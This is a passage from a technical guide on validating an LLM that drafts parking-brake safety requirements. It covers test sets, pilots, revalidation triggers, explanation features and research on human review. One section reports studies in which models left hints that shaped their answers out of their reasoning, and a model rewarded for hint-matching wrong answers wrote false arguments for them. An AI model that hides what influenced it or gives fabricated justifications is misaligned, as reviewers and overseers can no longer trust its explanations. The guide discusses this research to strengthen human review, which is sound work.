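A reference set that reflects ordinary work will contain few of the cases most likely to cause trouble. The team should therefore collect a separate set of hard cases, such as two passages that give different release times, a table that disappears when software converts the file to text, or a holding requirement with no time limit. In the last case, the right answer is to leave the value open and flag it as unspecified.

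The choice of test items strongly affects the results. In their September study, Shefa and colleagues repeated the test with 20 requirements that engineering students with no systems engineering training had written in 20 minutes. The faults were more obvious than those in the NASA set, and all ten models found a larger share of them. GPT-5's detection rate rose from 47% to 61%, and the share of its flags that were correct rose from 39% to 97%. A company that built its reference set from obviously bad requirements would greatly overestimate how well a checker would work on professional ones.

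The hard cases need a separate score, because a combined score would depend on how many hard and ordinary items the team happened to include. A failure in a hard case can also be useful without any statistics. For example, if the generator reliably loses table values, the team can exclude specifications with tables from the approved task until someone fixes the conversion.

### Piloting beside the existing process

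The reference set tests only the application, but the project depends on the application and its reviewers together. Graydon and Lehman argue that the performance of the complete system is what matters, and that supervising an LLM is a different task from doing the work oneself. They also ask what a team should compare the LLM with. One alternative is giving people a checklist of common defeaters, which may provide much of the benefit without an LLM.

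For the brake, engineers on a new project could write the requirements as usual, with a checklist of failure conditions. Only their set would enter the baseline. A colleague who has not seen that set would review the generator's drafts. Another engineer would then judge the differences between the two sets without knowing which set each requirement came from. The team would compare the errors and omissions left in each set after review, and the hours spent on each.

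A pilot on one project is too small to establish an error rate. It is more useful for finding practical problems, such as reviewers being unable to open the source passage quickly, or corrections to the drafts taking longer than writing them by hand. A pilot can't reveal a requirement that both groups missed, so the team should add any that are found later in the project.

### Recording the decision and a fallback

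The results are used to decide whether to release the application, release it for a narrower task or reject it. The record should let someone who wasn't there understand the decision. For the brake generator, it would include the exact configuration, the approved task, the test results with their intervals, the known weaknesses, the review that every draft must receive and the person who accepted the remaining risk. NASA's minimum set of documents also includes an assessment of whether AI suits the task and a plan for switching to another model or provider.

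The team needs to decide in advance when to stop using the generator and what to do then. It might stop after one wrong safety figure reaches the baseline, and return to the previous validated version or to manual drafting. It can return to the previous version only if the provider still offers it, and to manual drafting only if the schedule leaves engineers time to write 200 requirements and enough of them still know how.

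### When to validate again

Detection fell from 47% with GPT-5 to 27% with GPT-5.1, which is a good reason to treat a model upgrade as a new application until tests show otherwise. Other changes also require new tests.

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | The full reference set and the hard cases |
| New prompt template, search or settings | The same tests, including projects that nobody used to tune the change |
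| New carmaker, language or type of brake | Tests on items of the new kind, then a short pilot |
| Reviewers suddenly correct many more or far fewer drafts | A close check of a random sample, covering both the drafts and the reviews |
| A serious error reaches the baseline | Tests on that case and similar ones, which then join the hard cases |

To compare two versions, the team should run both on the same items and examine those where the results differ. Suppose that, out of 300 items, the new version fails on nine that the old one got right and succeeds on one that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The overall failure rates might be 3% for the old version and 5.7% for the new one, with overlapping confidence intervals, so someone who looked only at the overall results could easily miss the decline.

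A small monthly check can catch a large decline after an unannounced model update. For example, the team could run 50 randomly chosen items and investigate if four or more fail. If the true failure rate stays at 2%, this raises a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 10%, the check has about a 75% chance of detecting it in the first month. The check would usually miss a rise from 2% to 4%, so the team still needs the full test whenever it knows something has changed.

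## Explanations that help a reviewer

Even a validated application will get some of the 200 brake drafts wrong, and a reviewer has to find the wrong ones. An explanation feature is anything the application shows with an output to help a person judge it, such as a source link or a confidence signal. Otten and colleagues recommend such features for medium-risk applications "to justify reasoning paths". They point out that engineers must be able to trace and justify every design decision but can see little of an LLM's reasoning or sources.

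The phrase "justify reasoning paths" combines two aims. One is to give the reviewer grounds for accepting or rejecting a draft, which an LLM application can do fairly well. The other is to show how the model arrived at the draft, but the evidence that an application can do this is poor.

### Six explanations of one requirement

Suppose section 4.2 of the customer specification requires the brake to hold a fully loaded car on a 20% slope, and section 7.3 requires it to hold a car with a trailer on a 12% slope. The generator mixes up the two requirements and drafts "The brake shall hold the fully loaded vehicle on slopes of up to 12%." The automatic check for unsupported numbers does not flag this sentence, because 12% appears in the retrieved passages. The table uses invented displays to show what six explanation features might add.

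| Feature | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source link | Section 7.3, with "12% slope" highlighted | Whether the passage is about the same load |
| Stated reason | "12% is the steepest slope the customer specifies" | Whether the specification gives a steeper one |
| Reasoning steps | Find the slope limits, take 12% from section 7.3, apply it to the loaded car | Whether a limit for trailers applies to a car without one |
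| Confidence signal | 94% | Nothing about the slope itself |
| Disagreement between runs | 12% in nine runs, 20% in one | Which figure the specification supports |
| Assumptions and gaps | "Assumes a dry road. No time limit given." | Whether the carmaker agrees, and what the limit should be |

**Source links.** Links are safer when the application numbers the passages it puts into the prompt and the model cites them by number. Ordinary software can then confirm that the passage exists and display its text. If the model writes a reference from memory instead, it may hallucinate the reference.

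Even a genuine link can point to a passage that doesn't support the draft. Highlighting makes this easier to miss, because a reviewer who sees "12% slope" without the heading "Towing a trailer" will think it matches the draft perfectly. The display should include the heading and the whole paragraph. A link also can't lead the reviewer to a passage the model didn't use, such as section 4.2.

**Stated reasons.** When the model gives a reason after writing the draft, the draft is part of its input, so it tends to produce a reason that fits the draft even if the figure is wrong. The reason is still useful if the reviewer can check it. A reviewer can check whether 12% is "the steepest slope the customer specifies", but "12% ensures robust performance in typical conditions" gives them nothing to look up. The team could require every reason to name a passage, a calculation or an assumption.

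**Reasoning steps.** Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer because the prompt asks for them or their developers trained them to. Each step becomes input for the next, which often improves the answer. The reviewer can check the arithmetic and look for jumps in the reasoning, such as the one from a trailer to a loaded car. But the steps may leave out what determined the answer.

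**Confidence signals.** An application can ask the model for a percentage, or calculate one from the scores the model gives to possible tokens. If the 94% comes from token scores, it means that "12" was a very likely continuation of "slopes of up to" in that prompt. It doesn't measure whether the customer asked for that figure.

A confidence score can be informative without being a good reason to skip a review. Suppose the application marks 150 of the 200 drafts as high confidence, and four of the ten wrong drafts are among them. The error rate is 12% in the low-confidence group and under 3% in the high-confidence group, so it makes sense to review the 50 low-confidence drafts first. But a reviewer who stops there misses four errors. The team can measure these rates on its reference set before deciding how reviewers should interpret a score of "94%".

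**Disagreement between runs.** The application runs the same prompt several times and marks the places where the results differ. In the example, a majority vote would choose the wrong figure and discard the one run that gave 20%, while marking the difference would alert the reviewer to it. If each run had an independent 10% chance of getting a figure wrong, ten runs would disagree about 65% of the time. But Zhou and colleagues found that repeated runs tend to succeed or fail together, so agreement is weak evidence that a draft is correct.

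**Assumptions and gaps.** The model can be prompted to list the conditions a draft depends on and the information its sources lacked. This list is one of the few features that can point towards an omission, such as the missing time limit. But the model may leave items out. In the example, the list includes the dry road but not the trailer, and even an empty list would not show that the requirement was complete.

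### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if a knowledgeable reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it describes what led the model to its output. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers can't easily interpret a model's internal reasoning, so they usually look for behaviour inconsistent with the written steps.

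Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness down into four conditions:

- Each step matters, so replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- The answer depends on the steps, and not on something else, such as an old sample requirement that the model copied.
- The steps include every factor that had an important influence, though not every internal calculation.
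- The reasoning is sound by the standards of the field.

The last condition fits awkwardly with the other three. Barez and colleagues say it isn't strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but then treat all four conditions as jointly necessary. A reviewer would learn a lot from a faithful account of bad reasoning, because it would show how a limit for trailers ended up in a requirement for a loaded car.

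A model's written steps can differ from its internal computation even in simple arithmetic. Barez and colleagues describe research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features worked like a lookup table for "something near 36 plus something near 60", while others did the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is a correct way to add the numbers, but the model's explanation left out the lookup.

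They suggest that the way LLMs compute makes this hard to avoid. A model processes many things in parallel and can reach the same answer by several routes, while a written explanation describes one route, step by step. In one example, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted from its reasoning. Much of the evidence about internal computation comes from smaller models, so it is less certain how well it applies to the largest ones.

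### Testing whether a model mentions what influenced it

In the best-known test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint about the answer. They pick out the cases in which the hint influenced the answer and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic published the results of such a test in April 2025 under the title *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer and fake metadata containing the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful explanations were substantially longer on average than the faithful ones, so a reviewer shouldn't treat detail as a sign that an explanation is faithful.

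Anthropic also tried to improve faithfulness by training Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, where it would need its written reasoning more. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The model learned to choose these answers over 99% of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. It often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

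Anthropic acknowledges that the situations were contrived and that the questions were too easy for the models to need written reasoning. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Even a good score would be limited evidence of faithfulness, because a model can mention the hint and still leave out other influences.

Later models vary widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges a hint that influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with six kinds of hint, 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted it better than model size did, so a team can't assume that a larger model's explanations are more faithful.

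The exact percentages also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning text but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress any mention of it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a reviewer who sees only a short justification under each requirement may miss information in the reasoning text.

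### Testing whether the written steps affect the answer

In a different experiment, Jia and Mu (2026, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*) took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined the answer.

The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model from Google.

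| Type of question | Correct answers before the change | Planted errors that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and specialist knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the school mathematics problems, the error usually didn't affect the model's answer. A reviewer might see "2 + 3 = 7" in the middle of an explanation that ends with the correct answer. On the hard questions, the model followed the written steps much more often, including the wrong ones.

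The researchers planted different kinds of error in the mathematics and in the other questions, which could have exaggerated the difference. When they compared only numerical errors, 3.9% still led to a wrong answer in school mathematics, compared with 64.5% in harder multi-step arithmetic. The pattern also appeared in a Llama model, but was weaker in a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning. All three models had between seven and nine billion parameters.

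This result is compatible with Anthropic's finding that explanations were on average less faithful on harder questions, because the two experiments measured different things. Jia and Mu tested whether the answer depended on the written steps, while Anthropic tested whether the steps mentioned an outside influence. A model can need its written calculation to solve a difficult problem and still not mention that it took the starting figure from a hint.

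A model can also keep writing reasoning steps after its answer is fixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work that calls such reasoning "performative" because the extra steps no longer affect the result. The brake team therefore can't take sound reasoning as proof that a draft is right, or faulty reasoning as proof that it is wrong. Stronger models released since these experiments may do better, but models differ widely enough that the team has good reason to test the one it uses.

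### What it means to "justify reasoning paths"

Current LLMs can't reliably provide what Otten and colleagues recommend, if the recommendation is taken literally. A reviewer can't tell from the text alone whether a chain of reasoning describes how the LLM produced the draft.

The demand for justification is easier to satisfy if "justify" refers to the requirement instead of the model. Section 4.2 justifies a requirement for a 20% slope regardless of how the model found the figure. If the model had copied 20% from an old project and then cited section 4.2, its explanation would be unfaithful, but the reviewer could still open the section and confirm that the requirement was correct, which is enough for output review.

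Barez and colleagues discuss a similar argument from medicine. A model might copy the right diagnosis from a similar case and then justify it with textbook knowledge, and that explanation would still help a doctor verify the diagnosis. They reply that such explanations can encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors. This concern applies to some extent to the brake example, because a generator that copies from old projects will eventually copy an outdated figure. The reviewer will catch the error if the specification contains the right figure, but the team would also like to know why such errors keep happening.

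To find out, the team can run experiments instead of asking the model. The team could remove section 7.3 from the prompt and repeat the run ten times. If the slope changes from 12% to 20%, section 7.3 contributed to the error. The team could also imitate the hint test by adding a sample requirement with a 12% slope to a prompt whose specification requires 20%, then counting how many drafts switch to 12% and how many of those mention the sample in their explanations.

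Barez and colleagues want anyone who presents a model's written reasoning as an explanation of the model to report the results of tests like these. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 research papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning, and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning was faithful. In medical AI, 14 of 35 papers did so. An engineering team makes the same assumption if it records "shows reasoning steps" as proof that its application is explainable.

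### Whether explanations improve decisions

An accurate explanation can still make a reviewer's decisions worse. The main danger is over-reliance, which means accepting an output that checking would have shown to be wrong.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people work on three sets of tasks with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

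*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people may as well trust the AI or do the task themselves. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. How much they over-relied on it depended on the difficulty of the task and the explanation, and on the money they could earn. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone.

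The two results are compatible. A good explanation of a maze lets people see whether the route runs into a wall, whereas a paragraph of fluent reasons gives them something to agree with. For the brake, showing the source passage beside the draft is closer to the maze explanation. If finding the right section takes three minutes and reading a displayed passage takes 20 seconds, displaying the passage reduces the time to check 200 drafts from ten hours to about one. But this works only when the display shows the right passage, and a convincing link to the wrong one, in section 7.3, could make the reviewer less likely to search for section 4.2.

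*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for LLM answers. In its experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with the help of an LLM. Explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the application provided sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. This is a good argument against polishing explanations, because an application that hides a contradiction between two passages also hides a sign that the answer may be wrong.

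Expressions of uncertainty can also help, depending on their wording. In "*I'm Not Sure, But...*", a 2024 experiment in which 404 participants answered medical questions, Kim, Liao and colleagues found that first-person expressions of doubt made people agree with the system less often and answer more accurately. They reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

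None of these participants was reviewing safety requirements, and an engineer responsible for a brake has more reason to check than someone solving a maze. But the engineer also has 200 drafts to review. The team should therefore treat a stated reason as optional and focus on making the source quick to read.

### An evidence record for medical devices

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that attaches this kind of evidence to every LLM output in medical device safety. Its basic unit is a "source-linked safety item", a draft statement stored with what a reviewer needs to judge it. The paper's example is a software change to an infusion pump, which delivers fluid to a patient and must raise an alarm if the line is blocked. The last column applies some of the fields to the brake.

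| Field | Infusion pump | Parking brake |
|---|---|---|
| Draft statement | A late alarm could leave the patient with too little fluid | The brake holds the loaded car on a 12% slope |
| Source evidence | Alarm requirement, earlier failure analysis, test and complaint records | Section 7.3 |
| Rationale | The new detection threshold may delay the alarm at low flow | 12% is the steepest slope specified |
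| Assumptions | Staff rely mainly on the alarm | The limit for trailers also applies without one |
| Uncertainty flags | Check sources for low flow; possible duplicate | Section 4.2 gives 20% |
| Reviewer's decision | Edit and merge with an existing item | Change to 20% |
| Reviewer's reason | The existing item lacks the new cause | Section 7.3 covers towing only |

Automatic checks look for weak sources, contradictions, duplicates and disagreement between models before an expert sees the item. Gangopadhyay and colleagues stress that these checks cannot prove an item correct. They also want the system to find the affected items when a requirement changes and send them back for review. For the brake, a new edition of the customer specification would reopen every requirement that cites a changed section. The system could not find these requirements from stated reasons without source links.

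The proposal is based on a review of 90 papers about LLMs in safety engineering. Of these, 38 relied mainly on writing good prompts, 15 on retrieving documents and eight on knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked items. Another 26 were discussion papers. Explanations that can be traced to a company's own documents were therefore still uncommon in this research.

The system has no test results yet. The planned evaluation would compare prompts alone, prompts with document retrieval, and the complete system. Experts would rate each source as direct support, partial support, no support or a contradiction, and the researchers would measure how long the review takes. The brake team could use the same four ratings on its own links. A link to section 7.3 would count as a failure, even though the section exists and contains the right number for a trailer.

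### Justifications for vehicle faults

A reviewer can learn very little about a system's explanations from its accuracy figure, as a system for diagnosing vehicle faults shows. In *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models*, Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch (2026) connected real control hardware to a simulated petrol engine and injected six kinds of fault. When a test run broke a safety requirement, software summarised the sensor readings in words and numbers. An LLM then had to identify the fault, and the design also calls for a written justification that a test engineer can accept or reject.

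The two best models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each identified the fault in 31 of 38 recordings (81.6%). Qwen2.5 3B did so in 29, and Mistral 7B in only four, because it gave nearly every recording the same label. The 95% interval for the best result is wide, from about 66% to 92%, because there were so few recordings.

For this test, however, the researchers told the models to return only the fault label, so that the wording of any explanation would not affect the comparison. This is sensible, but it means that the 81.6% does not measure the quality of the justifications.

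The errors suggest that the explanations help least when two faults look alike, which is when an engineer most needs them. The models mostly confused physically close faults, especially random noise and a constant offset in the accelerator pedal signal. These two faults produced similar summaries, so a justification that cited the summary could fit either. Abboush and colleagues remark that the explanations "stayed plausible even when a label was wrong" and attribute this to the closeness of the faults.

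A simple test would be to hide the label and ask engineers to name the fault from the justification alone. If they couldn't tell noise from an offset, the justification wouldn't help reviewers choose between them. The brake team could similarly hide a slope figure and ask its reviewers to guess it from the cited passage.

### What EASA asks of an explanation

Aviation has the most detailed official advice on this subject. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* is Issue 02 of the concept paper on which the agency bases its AI rulemaking. It distinguishes the information developers and investigators need to understand a model from "operational explainability", the information users need to understand how a system reached its result. Issue 02 doesn't yet cover LLMs, and its example users are flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, but its five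 attributes also apply quite well to reviewing requirements.

| Attribute | What EASA asks for | Parking brake |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | A clear and unambiguous explanation that supports the user's task | "Section 4.2: 20%, fully loaded" instead of a similarity score |
| Relevance | Information with which the user can judge whether the output is appropriate | The source passage, assumptions and conflicting passages |
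| Level of abstraction | Detail suited to the task, the situation and the user's expertise | One line for an expert, definitions for a new engineer |
| Timeliness | An explanation when the user needs it, with more on request | The passage beside the draft, the reasoning steps one click away |
| Validity | A valid explanation for each relevant output | Tests of whether the links support the drafts |

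Relevance is the most useful of these, because it makes an explanation's value depend on the decision it supports. EASA suggests that a relevant explanation might include the system's goal, the context it considered, the sources of its data, the steps of its reasoning and the weight it gave to each factor. The last item is risky for an LLM, because the model could easily write down factor weights that had nothing to do with its answer.

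Validity is the attribute that would rule out such an explanation, but it gets the least attention. EASA devotes one sentence to it and suggests no way of showing that a system meets it, though it suggests ways for relevance and timing. The experiments on hints and altered steps could help to provide one for validity.

EASA's advice on detail also needs some adjustment for output review. It warns that a long explanation takes effort to absorb and that a very short one may leave the user without enough understanding. It adds that users who trust a system may accept fewer details. That suits a pilot with little time, but a brake reviewer who trusts the generator is the most likely to miss the 12%. The team could let reviewers hide the reasoning steps while always showing the source passage.

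EASA also counts what users learn in training as a kind of explanation, because it helps them interpret the system later. For example, a reviewer who knows that the generator confuses limits for different loads will check whether section 7.3 mentions a trailer. In the summary of transparency in its September 2026 paper, EASA similarly asks for information about a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs", at a level that fits the safety context.

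The timing of an explanation also affects the reviewer's independence. EASA recommends giving some information before a system acts, for instance when the crew needs time to react. The brake application could likewise show reviewers the customer's passages and ask them for the slope figure before showing the draft, so that they work out the answer first, as they should with expected test results.

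## How well human review works

A person still has to find the errors that remain after application validation, automatic checks and explanation features. Suppose 20 of the 200 drafted brake requirements are faulty and a reviewer catches 60% of them. The reviewer corrects 12, and the other eight enter the baseline.

A human reviewer who caught 60% of problems would be doing fairly well. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked professional developers to review short programs containing planted problems. Without help from an LLM, the median review found half of the problems.

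### Why a second reviewer may add little

If a second reviewer also catches 60% of faults, and their misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, they would on average find 4.8 of the remaining eight faults and leave 3.2. But reviewers with similar training tend to miss similar things. Suppose neither engineer can see five of the 20 faults because both hold the same wrong belief about towing. Each can still catch 60% overall by finding 12 of the other 15. Together they would then miss those five faults and an average of 0.6 others, or 5.6 in all. A third reviewer with the same belief would only reduce this to 5.1.

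Omissions add to the total, because the drafts in the table also lack ten needed requirements and a reviewer notices 20% of such gaps. In the last row, each reviewer has half the time, and the catch rates fall to an assumed 40% for faults and 5% for gaps. All these rates are invented.

| Review | Faulty drafts left | Missing requirements left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| One reviewer | 8 | 8 | 16 |
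| Two, with unrelated misses | 3.2 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| Two, with five faults hidden from both | 5.6 | 6.4 | 12 |
| The same two, with half the time each | 8.3 | 9 | 17.3 |

With these numbers, two hurried reviewers leave slightly more errors than one reviewer given the full time, though the total hours are the same.

A team can estimate how many faults two reviewers have both missed by comparing their lists. If each finds 12 faults and seven are on both lists, the second reviewer found 7/12 of the faults the first one found. Assuming the second reviewer found the same share of all the faults, there are about 12 × 12/7, or 21, in total. The two lists contain 17 different faults, so both reviewers missed about four. This method works only if the reviewers miss faults independently. Suppose there are 20 faults, and five are hidden from both reviewers. If each still finds 12, the lists would share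 about ten, and the estimated total would be only 14.

Checkers that work in very different ways can miss faults nearly independently of each other. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a test in which faults were planted in AI agents' work on clinical tasks. A rule-based checker found 71% of the faults, a majority vote of LLM judges found 87%, and the two together found 97%. If their misses were unrelated, the combined rate would be 96%. The benchmark's own grader found 91%, but it passed all 38 runs in which an agent had skipped a required laboratory check. The brake team should therefore measure the catch rate for omissions separately, because a checker with a good overall rate can still miss every omission.

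A second LLM could also check the drafts, but *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found that models accept false assurances more readily than false alarms.

### Students inspecting requirements with ChatGPT

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM helps people inspect requirements. Thirty-four computer engineering students at the University of Florence inspected 40 requirements for the video game Arkanoid and, a week later, 39 for the video game Snake. About half of the requirements contained a "smell", a sign of a possible quality problem, such as a vague pronoun, a weak verb or a figure that contradicts another requirement. The students looked for nine kinds of smell and judged whether each one they found was harmful.

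The experiment had a crossover design, so every student worked both with and without ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Half of the students used it in the first session and the other half in the second.

The students' detection scores, measured by F1 as in the stock exchange tests, were about 8% lower with ChatGPT. However, the 95% credible intervals (the ranges in which the true averages probably lie) overlapped, so the paper's statement that LLM support "negatively affects" detection is stronger than the data justify. The students saved no time with ChatGPT, and they judged the harmfulness of the smells they had found equally well with or without it.

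The experiment also suggests that students learned less if they began with ChatGPT. Those who began without it improved by about 12% between sessions, and those who began with it by 6–7%. Broccia and colleagues think that early reliance on the model may keep novices from developing their own way of inspecting. This is plausible, but the design can't show it clearly. Group and session together determine whether a student had ChatGPT, so the scores alone can't separate slower learning from the direct effect of using it. If ChatGPT lowers scores, the group that switched to it should have improved less, but its reported improvement was larger. The reported improvements therefore depend on how the statistical model divides up the differences in scores.

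The results apply only loosely to the brake team. The students were novices, the models are old, and most of the smells were faults of wording that ordinary software can flag. The students did not have to notice a missing requirement or compare a figure with a customer specification. They also used the LLM as an assistant, whereas the brake reviewers judge drafts written by an LLM.

### Over-reliance among experts

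Experts may rely on AI less blindly when they do their own work. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in their tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of over-reliance was much weaker in studies where experts did a realistic task from their own field. These included all four studies that found no over-reliance.

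The studies in that comparison also differ in their tasks and AI systems, so expertise may not be the whole explanation, and an experiment on radiologists gives good reason to doubt that it is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

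| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Like the radiologists, brake reviewers are experts doing a task from their own job, and they may also see many good drafts before the first bad one. But the radiologists did not have real patients' care at stake, and a useful product would make far fewer mistakes than the suggestions they saw.

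Other medical experiments had similar results. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast cancer assessments, doctors with more training had much lower odds of following wrong advice (odds ratio 0.09), but the sample of 20 residents was too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice made people less accurate than no advice. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to check, which is another reason to put the source passage beside each brake requirement.

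### Experiments with practising engineers

The best evidence on engineers comes from code review. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, carried out 72 reviews. They worked alone in a third of the reviews, started from a review written by GPT-4 in another third, and started from a list of every problem planted in the code in the rest. The researchers presented this list as the work of an AI.

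GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, but developers who started from them finished with a median of 50%, the same as those who worked alone. If they had searched the rest of the code as well as the unaided developers did, they would have found about half of the remaining 58% and finished with about 71%. The aided developers reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

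The developers' comments help to explain this. Those who started from GPT-4's review mostly commented on the places it mentioned. Together, their comments covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for developers who worked without it. Showing two reviewers the same LLM output can therefore lead them to miss the same problems, which makes the second reviewer less useful.

The developers saved no time either. Their reviews averaged 56 minutes with GPT-4's help and 42 without it, although the difference was not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automatic review only after the developer has finished a manual one. GPT-4 is an old model and each group had only 24 reviews, so the findings about how people searched are more likely to apply to current tools than the percentages are.

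Telling reviewers that an LLM wrote something doesn't make them check it more thoroughly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed code. People had written all of the code, but some sections were labelled as LLM-generated. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when it was complex. The length of their eye movements, which shows whether people read closely or skim, hardly changed. The researchers did not measure how many faults the participants found, so the extra time may still have been useful. But labelling the brake requirements as machine-generated does not replace a proper review procedure.

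Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt printed in the label, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. A brake reviewer could use the retrieved passages in the same way.

Trials inside companies mostly record developers' opinions. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), nine developers used an LLM reviewer for 15 days, and four agreed that it saved time. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at WirelessCar generally preferred to see the LLM's review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Tufano and colleagues advise against this order, so a team shouldn't choose its procedure based on which one reviewers prefer.

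### Siddique's four working orders

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) mathematically models how the order of work affects the quality of a safety analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product could cause harm. It measures quality as the share of real safety issues that the final list includes. The "competence shadow" is the narrowing of an engineer's thinking by an AI's output, which makes the engineer less likely to think of some hazards.

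There are four arrangements:

- **Model first:** the LLM writes the analysis, and people review it.
- **Independent work:** people and the LLM each write an analysis without seeing the others', and a lead analyst combines them.
- **Auxiliary tasks only:** people do all the safety reasoning, and the LLM handles formatting, templates and cross-references.
- **Human first:** a person writes the analysis, then asks the LLM what is missing.

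The brake team uses the model-first order, which Siddique calls the unexamined default in research on the subject.

In the formulas, *h* is the share of issues a person finds alone, *m* is the share the LLM finds alone, and *k* is the number of people. Siddique sets *h* to 0.85 and *m* to 0.65.

| Working order | Share of issues found | Siddique's result |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | *m* + (1 − *m*)[1 − (1 − *ath*)ᵏ] | 0.68 |
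| Independent work | 1 − *rs* − (1 − *r*)(1 − *h*)ᵏ(1 − *m*) | 0.88 |
| Auxiliary tasks only | *h*(1 − *ef*) | 0.84 |
| Human first | *h* + (1 − *h*)*c*(1 − *v*)*m* | 0.90 |

In the model-first formula, the LLM finds 65% of the issues and the reviewer searches for the rest. The factor *a* is the share of the reviewer's usual ability to find issues that remains after reading the LLM's output. The LLM's way of dividing up the problem leaves 80% of the possible issues easy to find. The reviewer spends only 30% of the effort looking for new issues, because checking the LLM's issues takes the rest. The reviewer also keeps only 70% of any new findings, since it is easy to doubt a hazard missing from the LLM's output. Multiplying these gives *a* = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. The factor *t* = 0.6 means that managers have cut the analysis time by 40% because the LLM seems so fast. With both factors applied,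 one reviewer adds only three percentage points to the LLM's 65%.

The independent formula allows for shared blind spots. Misses are linked with probability *r* = 0.3, and when they are, everyone misses an issue with probability *s* = 0.4. For auxiliary tasks, *e* = 0.03 is the probability of giving the LLM a task that needed real safety judgement, and *f* = 0.5 is the share of issues this affects. In the human-first formula, the person accepts a share *c* = 0.7 of the LLM's valid additions, and *v* = 0.3 is how much the person's draft narrows the LLM's search.

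A person working alone finds 85%, so model-first work makes the analysis worse. Siddique states that these values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering.

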